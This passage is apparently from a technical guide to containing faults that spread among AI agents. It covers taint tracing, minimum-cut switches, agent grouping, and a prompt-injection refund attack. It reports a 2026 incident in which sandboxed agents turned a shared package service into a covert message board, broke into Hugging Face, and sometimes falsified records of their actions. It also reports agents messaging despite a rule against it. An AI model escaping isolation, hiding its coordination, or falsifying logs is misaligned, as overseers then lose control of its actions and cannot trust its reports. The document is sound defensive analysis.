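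Nagaraj and Lee add a limitation that applies to the refund attack. A fault can spread technically, for example through a shared password, or by persuasion, when one agent sends another a request that looks authorised. Under their assumptions, the ratios for the two channels add. If the technical ratio is 0.8 and the persuasion ratio is 0.4, neither channel could sustain an outbreak alone, but their combined ratio is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the agents. Separating passwords and tools by group would not stop S3 from sending F2 a convincing request, so the operator also has to restrict which agents can contact which others. If persuasion alone has a ratio above 1, technical boundaries put no limit on the outbreak.

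### Scoring how easily an attacker can move

Segmentedness leaves out indirect paths, and a count of reachable pairs doesn't account for some paths being easier to use than others. Network security metrics for lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one compromised machine to others, try to do better by weighting each link by how useful it is to the attacker.

Tyagi and Murugesan (2025), in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, give each link a weight between 0 and 1. A remote-login service might get 0.9, because an attacker who logs in can immediately continue to other machines, and a database port might get 0.2. The calculation then works as follows:

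1. Any machine directly reachable from the starting point counts as compromised.
2. Each further step succeeds with a probability equal to the weight of the link. Along a route, the probabilities multiply.
3. If several routes lead to the same machine, the attacker fails only if all of them fail. With probabilities *p* and *q*, the combined probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Lateral-movement susceptibility is the average probability that compromise of one machine leads to compromise of another, taken over all ordered pairs of different machines. The blast-radius estimate is the same average expressed as a percentage, except that it also counts each machine paired with itself, with a probability of 1.

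In the paper's example, a web server and an application server can reach each other, and the application server can reach a database over a link with a weight of 0.3. Within two steps, an attacker on the web server reaches the application server with certainty and the database with a probability of 0.3. An attacker on the application server reaches both other machines, and an attacker on the database reaches neither server. Susceptibility is (1 + 0.3 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/6 = 0.55, and the blast-radius estimate is 6.3/9 = 70%.

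The idea would suit agents, because a link that can trigger a payment should have a higher weight than one that carries sales figures. But each time the published formula repeats its calculation, it counts the same route again as if it were an independent chance. If the operator allows three steps instead of two, the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.51, even though the attacker gains no new route from the web server to the database. With enough repetitions, every pair that has any path gets a probability of 1, and the weights no longer matter.

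The formula also assumes that routes are independent, which Tyagi and Murugesan acknowledge may be wrong when an attacker uses one stolen password on several of them. Both work at ColorTokens, a security company, and their field evidence is a qualitative observation from a single company. An operator could still use weights to compare two proposed boundaries, preferably by simulating many attacks on the graph instead of using the formula.

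### Tracing where a fault has gone

These calculations help an operator design groups in advance, but a fault may already have left its group by the time an alert arrives. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the origin of a fault and its first visible symptom. Often, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and someone then acted on it. The refund attack also takes five steps from the email to the payment, through S1, S3, F2 and F3. If the payment triggers the alert, it is too late to contain the attack by closing the boundary around support.

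*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out the boundary after the alert. It relies on a distinction between authority and influence. Authority passes down a delegation tree, from each agent to those it gives tasks to, and can only narrow on the way, as in Muruaga's scheme. Influence can cross between branches. If O delegates one task to S1 and another to F2, neither has authority over the other, but S1's false summary can still reach F2 through S3.

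AIRLOCK records influence by requiring all messages, file accesses and outside actions to pass through a program on each host computer, or site. Agents never hold passwords themselves. The programs log what each run of an agent read and produced, and a central coordinator combines the logs into one graph, whose nodes include these runs.

When an alert names a faulty output, the coordinator marks it as tainted and follows the links forward. The rule takes account of time. A run *v* is tainted if

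- the fault started there, or
- *v* used something from a tainted run *u*, at or after the time when *u* became tainted.

Suppose S1 writes its false summary at 10:00, S3 reads it at 10:02, and F2 receives the refund request at 10:03. S3's and F2's runs are tainted, but a request that S3 sent at 9:55 is not. Neither is F1's work on an invoice, even though F1 is in the same group as F2. The rule would also cover the variant that Ji and colleagues' system view missed, in which S1 edits a customer's bank details and F2 looks them up later. This works only if the customer database is one of the stores that AIRLOCK logs.

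AIRLOCK tracks what an agent was exposed to, not what it understood or used. Unless a run declares which inputs it relied on, AIRLOCK counts everything delivered to it. This avoids having to trace influence through paraphrase, summaries and memory, a hard problem that *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists among the tasks for future systems. But it also taints harmless work, a problem similar to label creep. When Zhan and colleagues let three coding assistants revise a document together, three writes based on an outdated version tainted 11 of the 22 entries on their shared board.

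### The cheapest set of switches

Once AIRLOCK has identified the tainted runs, the simplest response is full quarantine, which pauses all of them and holds all their output. This also stops harmless work. A more selective response blocks only the routes that lead from tainted runs to protected actions, such as payments.

For this, AIRLOCK draws a second graph, *G*, of current work and the next steps that each run's permissions allow. It leaves out completed work, since nothing can stop that. All tainted runs connect to a starting point, *s*, and all protected actions connect to an end point, *t*. The operator has a set of switches, such as pausing a run, holding one message or revoking one permission. Each switch *a* removes a set of links *R*(*a*) and has a cost *c*(*a*), which estimates the healthy work it would interrupt. The problem is to choose the set of switches *C* that

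- minimises the sum of *c*(*a*) over all *a* in *C*,
- provided that no path from *s* to *t* remains once the links in every *R*(*a*) are gone.

This is a minimum cut in which one switch can remove several links at once. In the refund attack, if the alert comes before F2 has read the request, holding that message is enough and disrupts almost nothing. If F2 has read it, the false account number could appear in anything F2 produces in that run, so AIRLOCK has to block that run from drafting payments. F2 can still pay suppliers if it handles each payment in a separate run.

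A switch is useful only if it takes effect in time. AIRLOCK therefore counts a link as removed only if

time now + planning allowance + delay at the site < earliest time the link could act.

By default, the allowance is 0.05 seconds and the delay is 0.4 seconds. A switch with that delay is too slow to stop a payment that could leave in 0.3 seconds, so unless AIRLOCK finds a faster one, the payment may go through.

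An ordinary minimum cut, which minimizes the total weight of the links it removes, is easy to compute. If each link is a pipe whose capacity is its weight, the largest possible flow from *s* to *t* equals the total weight of the minimum cut, and fast algorithms for maximum flow have existed for decades.

Switches that remove several links make the problem much harder. Zhan and colleagues show this by translating set cover into their problem. Set cover is the problem of finding the smallest number of sets that together include every item on a list. In the translation, each item becomes a path from *s* to *t*, and each set becomes a switch that breaks the paths of the items in that set. Blocking every path then means covering every item, so a fast method for finding the best cut would also solve set cover quickly. The problem is therefore NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case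 quickly. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a solution better than about ln *n* times the optimum, where *n* is the number of items.

A single maximum-flow computation still gives the exact answer if each switch acts at one node and, for any two switches at the same node, the sets of links they remove either don't overlap or one contains the other. Most of AIRLOCK's switches meet both conditions. For example, pausing F2 stops everything it sends, revoking its payment permission stops only its payments, and holding one payment stops only that payment.

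A shared credential, such as one bank key for S3 and F2, breaks the pattern because revoking it removes links at two agents. AIRLOCK handles up to 12 such exceptions by running a maximum-flow computation for every combination of them, which takes up to 4,096 computations. With more than 12, it uses a slower general-purpose solver. Giving each agent its own credential therefore makes a fault easier to contain and also limits what a stolen key can do.

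The agents keep working while AIRLOCK computes the cut, so it first blocks more than it needs to. It then waits until every affected site has confirmed the block and the coordinator has read that site's log up to the moment of confirmation, before lifting any blocks the minimum cut doesn't require. Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted protected action can happen after this point, assuming that AIRLOCK has the correct source of the fault and that every interaction passes through its software. The median wait in their main tests was 0.18 seconds.

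### How the responses compared

Zhan and colleagues compared AIRLOCK with simpler responses in 54 runs. Each run had seven agents at three sites, working through one of seven workflows. The agents were ordinary programs that followed fixed plans, so every response was tested on the same fault. The alert correctly identified the faulty output and came either early or after other agents had started to read that output. A run counted as clean if no tainted protected action took place after the alert.

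| Response | Clean runs, of 54 | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the faulty agent's outgoing links | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's fixed team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop everything downstream in the plan | 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Optimised cut | 54 | 100% |

Stopping the fixed team, the response closest to containment by group, failed in 39 of the 54 runs because agents in other teams had already received the faulty data. Cutting the faulty agent's links, as G-Safeguard does after its own alerts, failed for the same reason. Responses not based on what the agents had read could stop the fault only by also stopping a great deal of healthy work.

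The evidence that the optimised cut is better than full quarantine is weak, despite the clear gap in the table. In 48 matched runs, the cut kept an average of 4.3 percentage points more healthy work, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to +10.6, so the difference could be chance. It also needed more than twice as many control messages. A simpler rule, which repeatedly picks the switch that removes the most links for its cost, was clean in all 54 runs and also kept a median of 100% of healthy work. So most of the benefit in these runs came from tracing the fault and having fine-grained switches, and little came from finding the exact optimum.

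The optimised cut did have a clear advantage in a saturated case, where every tainted run also took undeclared actions and started new tasks. All three responses below were clean in all 10 runs.

| Response in the saturated case | Clean runs, of 10 | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the fixed team | 10 | 54% |
| Full quarantine | 10 | 54% |
| Optimised cut | 10 | 100% |

Here the fixed team did as well as full quarantine, possibly because the fault didn't have time to leave the team. The faulty agent tried to delegate work beyond its authority, and AIRLOCK's built-in detector flagged this within a median of 0.14 seconds, about seven seconds before the planned alert. If that explains the result, fixed groups can work well when detection is fast.

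Zhan and colleagues also ran their plans on two widely used agent frameworks. With Google's A2A protocol, cancelling the faulty agent was clean in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent was clean in all 42 but kept none of the work at risk. With LangGraph, returning to a saved state from before the fault was clean in all 18 runs. However, it kept only 16% of the work without redoing it, and the agents repeated 25 outside actions. In the finance team, a repeated action could mean paying a supplier twice.

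To test AIRLOCK with real language models, Zhan and colleagues had agents prepare meeting rooms from a shared calendar and corrupted one booking. In every run with a fault, across six combinations of models, the model that read the false booking accepted it. After the alert, the agents made 135 wrong lamp changes and announcements without containment, and none with quarantine or the optimised cut. When the false booking affected all the rooms, quarantine stopped an assistant from answering questions about the schedule, while the cut let it answer five of six correctly.

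### Where the result may not hold

Zhan and colleagues designed the system, the tests and the versions of the rival methods they ran. They recorded their predictions in an internal log before each experiment and report the predictions that failed. This makes the results more credible, but no independent group has repeated the experiments.

Their results depend on the operator marking the right actions as protected. In one test, a smart-home assistant had read a faulty schedule before the alert. The researchers had marked lamp commands as protected but not answers, so the optimised cut stopped every wrong lamp command that would have followed but let the assistant keep answering questions. About 33 of its 45 answers per run relied on the faulty schedule. If the company protected only payments, AIRLOCK could stop the $4,800 refund while support still emailed the attacker to confirm it was on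 its way.

In the main tests, the alert also identified the origin of the fault, but a real alert may identify only a symptom. Zhan and colleagues tested alerts of this kind in 36 runs, in which AIRLOCK traced backwards and ranked the possible origins. It ranked the symptom first and the true origin second every time. Containing only the first candidate was enough in 27 runs, but failed in all nine runs of a workflow in which the origin had also sent bad data down other branches. If the payment triggered the alert in the refund attack, containing only the first candidate would stop the payment but leave S1's false summary available to other agents.

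Zhan and colleagues also consider only faults that do not adapt. They include prompt injection but exclude agents that deliberately evade the software. Every interaction has to pass through that software, so a fault could spread unrecorded through a folder that agents can reach directly. An attacker could also try to taint as much work as possible, so that containing the fault would be as disruptive as shutting everything down.

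Scale caused the clearest failure. Zhan and colleagues ran 63 agents across 16, 32 and 63 sites, and only one of 22 runs was clean. The central coordinator could not keep up with the logs. At 63 sites, a typical entry arrived 52 to 91 seconds late, depending on the run, although AIRLOCK needed less than a thousandth of a second to solve for the cut. AIRLOCK never falsely reported that it had contained a fault, but it could not stop actions taken before the relevant logs arrived. The simulator had predicted that every run at 32 sites would be clean because it assumed logs arrive instantly. The paper's more than 24,000 simulated runs therefore provide no evidence about the effect of log delays. Several coordinators might share the load, but Zhan and colleagues leave that to future work.

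Containment does not repair damage already done. AIRLOCK can't reverse a payment that has gone out or remove a false belief from an agent's memory. *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists recovery as an open problem.

### What fixed groups still offer

A fixed boundary works without a trace of the fault's route. The operator only needs to know which group the alert came from and which switches close that group's boundary, and can prepare and test the groups and switches in advance. When logs arrive a minute late, closing a fixed boundary may be the only response fast enough to contain the fault. It can also stop a fault whose route was never recorded, as long as the switches close every channel between the groups, including any customer records that S1 edits and F2 reads.

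Fixed groups also let the operator plan around a limit on how many agents a fault can reach. The 300-agent example suggests that sealed groups of 50 would limit an outbreak from a single source to about 37 agents, and groups of 25 would limit it to about 18. The operator can't know this limit in advance with a traced boundary, because the boundary's size depends on how far the fault has spread when the alert arrives.

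The two methods can work together. When an alert arrives, the operator closes the affected group's boundary at once, then traces the fault, stops any tainted work that has escaped, and reopens the links that the trace shows to be safe. AIRLOCK also blocks broadly first and releases later, but it has to trace the fault before it can decide what to block. Zhan and colleagues did not test a version that starts from a fixed group.

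Groups based on traffic are most useful for containment here because closing the boundary between them disrupts little work, although a fault may still spread outside its group. If support makes ten bank refunds a month, closing S3–F2 for an hour would delay a refund only about once in 73 closures, so an operator can tolerate many false alarms. Closures would be much more disruptive with an orchestrator in finance, because support would lose its coordinator each time.

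## When the groups no longer match the system

Groups that pass every test in April may no longer match the system by June. Agents may start to influence one another through a channel missing from the graph. The company may create new agents, retire old ones or change their jobs. A fault may also hit several groups at once without crossing a boundary between them, or leave the company and come back through somebody else's agents.

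### Unrecorded channels

An unrecorded channel is a way for agents to influence one another that the interaction graph omits. It often runs through something they share for another purpose, such as a calendar, a file store or the package service they install software from. Suppose F1 and S1 use the same package service, and the operator left it out of the graph because it has nothing to do with invoices or refunds. If S1 can leave a file there and F1 can read it, support can influence finance without using the S3–F2 link.

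Agents can communicate through a service that has no messaging feature if something one agent does there changes what another can see, even if that is only a list of recent downloads.

The usual sign of a mismatch is that an agent uses a fact it could not have received over any recorded link, such as when F1 mentions a complaint that only support has read. Another is that agents heavily use a service their tasks barely require.

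### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart coordinated through a package service and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives OpenAI's account, and a longer technical report adds detail. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside review by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

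The attack grew out of a test of how well the agents could exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and could install software from a service that OpenAI hosted.

1. In May, during earlier training, an agent left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found it and added their own notes, which turned the service into a message board. In its technical report, OpenAI explains that the agents could do this with the ordinary access they had for installing software.
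2. In early July, heavy use by the agents put the service out of action. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also wiped the board. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem.
3. By 8 July, agents had set up a new board on the rebuilt service in a different way.
4. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the main board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

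Wiping the board did not remove the channel, because the agents still shared the service. METR understood that the service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. It also found that another board had appeared about five hours before the main July board.

A graph of intended interactions, drawn beforehand, would have shown no way for one agent to reach another. If it contained only agents, the 1,200 that later used the board would have been separate nodes with no links, and Dube's segmentedness score would have been 1, the maximum. Adding the package service as a node would have made the graph a star, with every arrow pointing from the service to an agent, because the agents were there to download software.

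A permitted graph, by contrast, would have needed an arrow in both directions on each link, because the agents could also leave things on the service. Any of the 719,400 pairs of agents could therefore have communicated in two steps. The graph would have shown that the agents' isolation depended on how they used one shared service, though it would not have predicted an attack. Raftari (2026) argues in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that a service that separate runs can write to needs the same scrutiny as a system built for messages between agents.

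Once they could communicate, the agents formed groups that no one had planned. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams, and dozens or hundreds joined larger projects. One agent became an orchestrator and, by METR's estimate, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the orchestrator.

Outsiders still can't reconstruct these groups from the published data. Graber (2026) built a mathematical model of the incident in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* and found that the public record does not show which agent assigned work to which. Most agents in the model responded to what was on the board rather than to particular partners. Linking every two agents that used the board would not help either, because it would connect all 719,400 pairs.

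The figures are approximate. METR's team worked at OpenAI for six days, concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and lacked a small share of the agents' activity. Because of the volume of material, the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

### A controlled replication

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested how readily other agents would use a shared board, which the incident alone does not show. They used ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds reported incidents offline and compares each one with a control that lacks only the suspected cause.

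For this incident, the researchers ran 70 agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, each in a separate container on an offline network. Half could not finish their task, and a note in each one's workspace explained that its decryption key had gone to another agent by mistake. One line in the configuration listed a shared message board, and no rule forbade messages. In the control, the same line listed a read-only mirror instead. The board was still running, but nothing pointed to it.

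| Condition | Agents without a key that posted |
|---|---|
| Configuration lists the board | 11 of 35 |
| Configuration lists a read-only mirror | 0 of 35 |
| Added rule against messaging other agents | 39 of 50 |

When the board was listed, the first request for a key appeared 62 seconds after the first agent started, and all 35 agents without a key read other agents' posts. When the mirror was listed, none of the 70 agents posted, with or without a key.

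Wang and colleagues calculate that a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. They treat the agents as independent, but an agent may have posted because it had just read someone else's request, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the figure suggests. The run in the last row had 100 agents and an extra sentence about scoring, so its higher share shows only that the rule failed to stop messages, not that it encouraged them.

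The replication covers only the start of the incident. No agent passed on a key, because none of the 233 agents that held keys across the runs opened the board. Agents asked for help but did not get it, and the offline test could not include an attack on another company.

The agents also had a ready-made board, whereas OpenAI's agents had to build one from a package service. No agent in the control found the unlisted board, but this is weak evidence that hiding a shared service is enough, because OpenAI's agents searched much harder. Wang and colleagues advise keeping shared services out of the sandbox entirely.

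A single configuration line added one node and 70 links to the permitted graph, which created a possible route between all 2,415 pairs of agents. Operators should therefore redraw the graph whenever the configuration changes, not only when someone adds an agent.

### Changes in the agents and their jobs

Even a complete graph becomes outdated. During a sale, O might create five copies of S2, which clearly belong in support. But if O creates an agent to settle refund disputes by reading orders and drafting payments, that agent fits neither group. If the company moves S3 to supplier rebates, most of S3's work will be with finance. And if the company retires F1 without cancelling its credentials, they will still give access after F1 is gone from the graph.

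A new version of a model can also change how agents interact, even if every job and permission stays the same. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. It believes the behaviour spread from training that allowed agents to collaborate. An operator who replaces the model behind all six agents should therefore retest the groups.

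The groups are probably becoming outdated if they predict agents' interactions less accurately each month, or if a growing share of traffic crosses group boundaries. A decline in a single month may only mean that the agents were doing unusual work.

OpenAI warns that security gaps can arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. It recommends having AI agents continuously attack a live system to check that its most important guarantees still hold. In the example, one such guarantee would be that anything from support can reach F3 only through F2.

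### How clustering methods follow a changing graph

The simplest way to update groups is to run the clustering again from scratch. On a large system this is slow, and the result can change for no good reason, since O can switch teams when two divisions have the same score. Dynamic versions of Leiden, the subject of Lin and colleagues' work on large graphs, start from the previous groups instead. A basic version works as follows:

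1. Update the graph and list the nodes at the ends of every link that changed.
2. Check whether moving any listed node to a neighbouring group would raise *Q*.
3. When a node moves, add its neighbours to the list.
4. Once no move helps, refine and collapse the groups as in ordinary Leiden, and repeat on the smaller graph.

A local update saves work by ignoring nodes far from any change, so it may miss a division with a higher *Q*. For example, it would not merge finance with support when the company adds six separate teams. That merger would raise *Q* only because of the resolution limit, so missing it is an advantage here.

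A method that updates the groups to match every change in the system will also update them to match a harmful one. Suppose S3 starts sending messages directly to F1 and F3 and stops asking S2 to look up orders. The graph now has eight links, and the division with the highest *Q* puts S3 in the finance group.

| | Before the change | After, with the old groups | After, with updated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
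| S3's group | support | support | finance |
| *Q* | 0.357 | 0.117 | 0.180 |
| Boundary links | 1 | 3 | 1 |

With the old groups, the operator would see two new links across the boundary. With the updated groups, all of S3's links to finance count as internal, and the only boundary link is S1–S3, which existed before. An operator who counts boundary links would see no change. If finance's permission limits applied to all its members, S3 might also become eligible to approve payments.

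Another method, modularity over time, makes groups slower to change. It divides the log into periods, such as weeks, and scores all of them together. If week *t* has *m*ₜ links and its division scores *Q*ₜ, the total, apart from a constant factor, is

(sum over all weeks of *m*ₜ × *Q*ₜ) + ω × (number of times an agent keeps its group from one week to the next).

The setting ω is the reward for staying in the same group. In the example, moving S3 to finance raises the first part by 8 × (0.180 − 0.117) = 0.5 for each week that the new pattern lasts, but loses ω once. If ω is 2 and the new pattern follows a long normal record, the method keeps S3 in support for up to four weeks of the new pattern, then moves it to finance.

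The delay gives the operator time to notice the change, but it does not show whether the change was legitimate. The method can also change earlier group assignments. Because it scores all the weeks together, it puts S3 in finance from the first week of the new pattern, so the revised record counts messages that crossed a boundary at the time as internal.

### Frequent updates or fixed groups

Fixed groups would keep S3's new links visible. But if the company had moved S3 to supplier rebates, its ordinary work would keep triggering alerts, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. Closing the boundary in an emergency would cut S3 off from the agents it now works with. Its old permissions might also be too broad for support work and too narrow for its new job.

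The operator can avoid choosing between these problems by keeping the groups that the algorithm proposes separate from the groups that the system enforces. The algorithm can run every night, while monitors, permissions and switches stay attached to the approved groups until a person accepts a change. If the algorithm proposes moving S3, someone has to find out why S3 now looks like a finance agent. The operator should also keep dated copies of the old groups, so that anyone can still count last month's crossings against last month's boundaries.

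How often to review the groups depends on the system. Reviewing them after every change of model, tool or job makes more sense than relying on a fixed schedule alone, because a small team of agents may stay the same for a year and then change completely in one afternoon.

### One cause in every group

Some failures affect several groups without passing between them, so even a boundary that works perfectly does not stop them. If all six agents run on one model, and an update makes it misread dates written in a certain way, F1 in finance may pay invoices late on the same day that S3 in support refuses valid refunds.

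Even a rare shared cause of failure can undo most of the benefit of separate groups. Suppose each of six groups has a 1% chance of failing in any month. If the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail in the same month is one in a trillion. If one in ten of each group's failures comes from a cause that affects all six at once, the chance is about one in a thousand.

When unconnected groups fail together more often than their separate fault rates would predict, it is a sign that the groups no longer match the system. If finance and support each have a fault on 5% of days, independent faults should coincide about once a year. Six shared days in a year would be a strong reason to look for a common cause, even if the graph has no path between the affected agents.

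Reid and colleagues point out that a company can create many agents from one specification, so a single flaw can appear identically in all of them, unlike in a workforce of people with independent minds. They count a shared model, a shared prompt or a similar training background as a risk, so agents with different product names may be less varied than they seem. Each agent's label should therefore also cover its prompt and training background.

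Using different models may also help less than expected because agents can share a misleading environment. In one of ROGUE-AI's replications, the tests that an agent runs to check its work also wipe live records, so any agent that runs them does the same damage. Across 108 replications with five models from four vendors, differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in how often agents caused harm, while differences between models explained 2%.

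All five models caused harm in 18 of the replications, and none did in 51. The 51 are weak evidence that the models behave alike, because some replications at first lacked a detail or enough time for the harm to occur. The 18 are more informative, and make up almost a third of the 57 replications in which at least one model caused harm.

In the Hugging Face incident, many agents faced tasks that no model had ever solved. Such tasks made up 22% of the test (198 of 898) but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Dividing the agents into groups would not have made these tasks solvable, so agents in every group would still have had a reason to look for help. Giving them a permitted way to report that a task was impossible might have helped more.

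When the cause is shared, the operator has to correct it in every group instead of closing one boundary. In replications where models had caused harm at rates of 85% to 98%, Wang and colleagues followed each tool result with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. The warning reduced harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but rates among the other four models remained as high as 62%. Such a warning also requires someone to have identified the hazard first.

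### Interactions that cross organisations

The example has so far assumed that the company runs every agent that matters. Reid and colleagues describe three levels of governance, according to which rules bind all the agents that interact:

| Level | Who sets the rules | Basis for trusting other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | one organisation that runs every agent | their origin |
| Federated | several organisations, under a shared agreement | the agreement or a mediator |
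| Open | no central authority | checks on each interaction, or none |

One organisation can inspect and control the whole graph only at the singular level. At the federated level, it may know about its own agents and whatever the agreement requires others to disclose. In an open environment, it may know little more than which messages entered and left.

A company can move between these levels without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers gains an agent outside the company's control as soon as a customer uses an agent to interact with it. S1 may treat an email written by another company's agent as if it came from a person.

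This can create a path between finance and support that is missing from the company's graph. Suppose a supplier is also a customer and uses one agent for both roles. S3 sends that agent a message about a refund, and the agent repeats part of it in an invoice that F1 reads. Information has then passed from support to finance without using the S3–F2 link, so closing that link would not stop it. The supplier can see what its own agent did but not what happened inside either team.

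The operator can at least add one node for the outside world and link it to every agent with outside contacts. This node will often be a hub and may connect groups that otherwise look separate. A likely sign of such a connection is a message from outside that contains details only another group should have, although the operator usually can't tell how the sender got them.

The Hugging Face incident shows that when one company has evidence of an attack and another has the agents' logs, connecting them can take days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI, which had the logs, detected suspicious activity through its monitoring on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after the disclosure.

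Shared rules could shorten that delay by requiring companies to keep compatible logs and name a contact for questions about their agents. No operator can set such rules alone, and until they exist, it is safest to assume that anything sent to an outside agent may return through any other agent that reads outside material.

### Checking boundary links against a list

A useful routine check compares the boundary links in the logs with a list of those the operator has approved. In the example without O, the list has one entry: S3 may send F2 a refund request for a bank payment. The entry should give the direction, the kind of message, the reason for the link and the person responsible for it. The check then works as follows:

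1. Collect every interaction between the approved groups, including reads and writes in shared stores.
2. Compare each one with the list. A single unexpected message counts, however little traffic the link carries.
3. Ask the person responsible for the groups to explain each new link. Hold actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, in the meantime.
4. If the link has a legitimate purpose, add it to the list and check the permissions and containment plan again. If the log was wrong, correct it. If nobody can explain the link, block it and trace what it carried.

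This check would report S3's new links to F1 and F3 on the first day. It would miss that S3 had stopped consulting S2, because both are in the support group, so the operator should also watch for important links within a group that disappear.

Checking individual links is more useful than tracking an overall score because so many links are possible. Sixty agents in ten groups of six form 1,620 pairs across group boundaries. If 30 of these pairs are on the approved list, a message between agents in any of the other 1,590 needs an explanation, even though it would barely change *Q*.

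When monitoring finds a new link between agents, someone needs to be responsible for explaining it. An internal team at OpenAI saw activity on an improvised message board in late May. A monitoring alert led staff to it again on 27 June, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The people who led the response to the July outage did not understand what the board meant. A list of approved links for agents intended to work alone would have been empty, so the first exchange between two of them would have needed an explanation.

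The check also depends on logs that agents cannot alter. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found clear signs that agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, apparently in small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. An operator can reduce this risk by recording traffic at the shared service, outside the agents' sandboxes.

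Even accurate logs don't show channels that nobody records. The test with a harmless marked phrase can reveal such a channel if a phrase planted in the support group's material appears in a finance report, where it should never be. The test can miss channels that agents use only for certain tasks, so the operator should repeat it with new phrases whenever the system changes.
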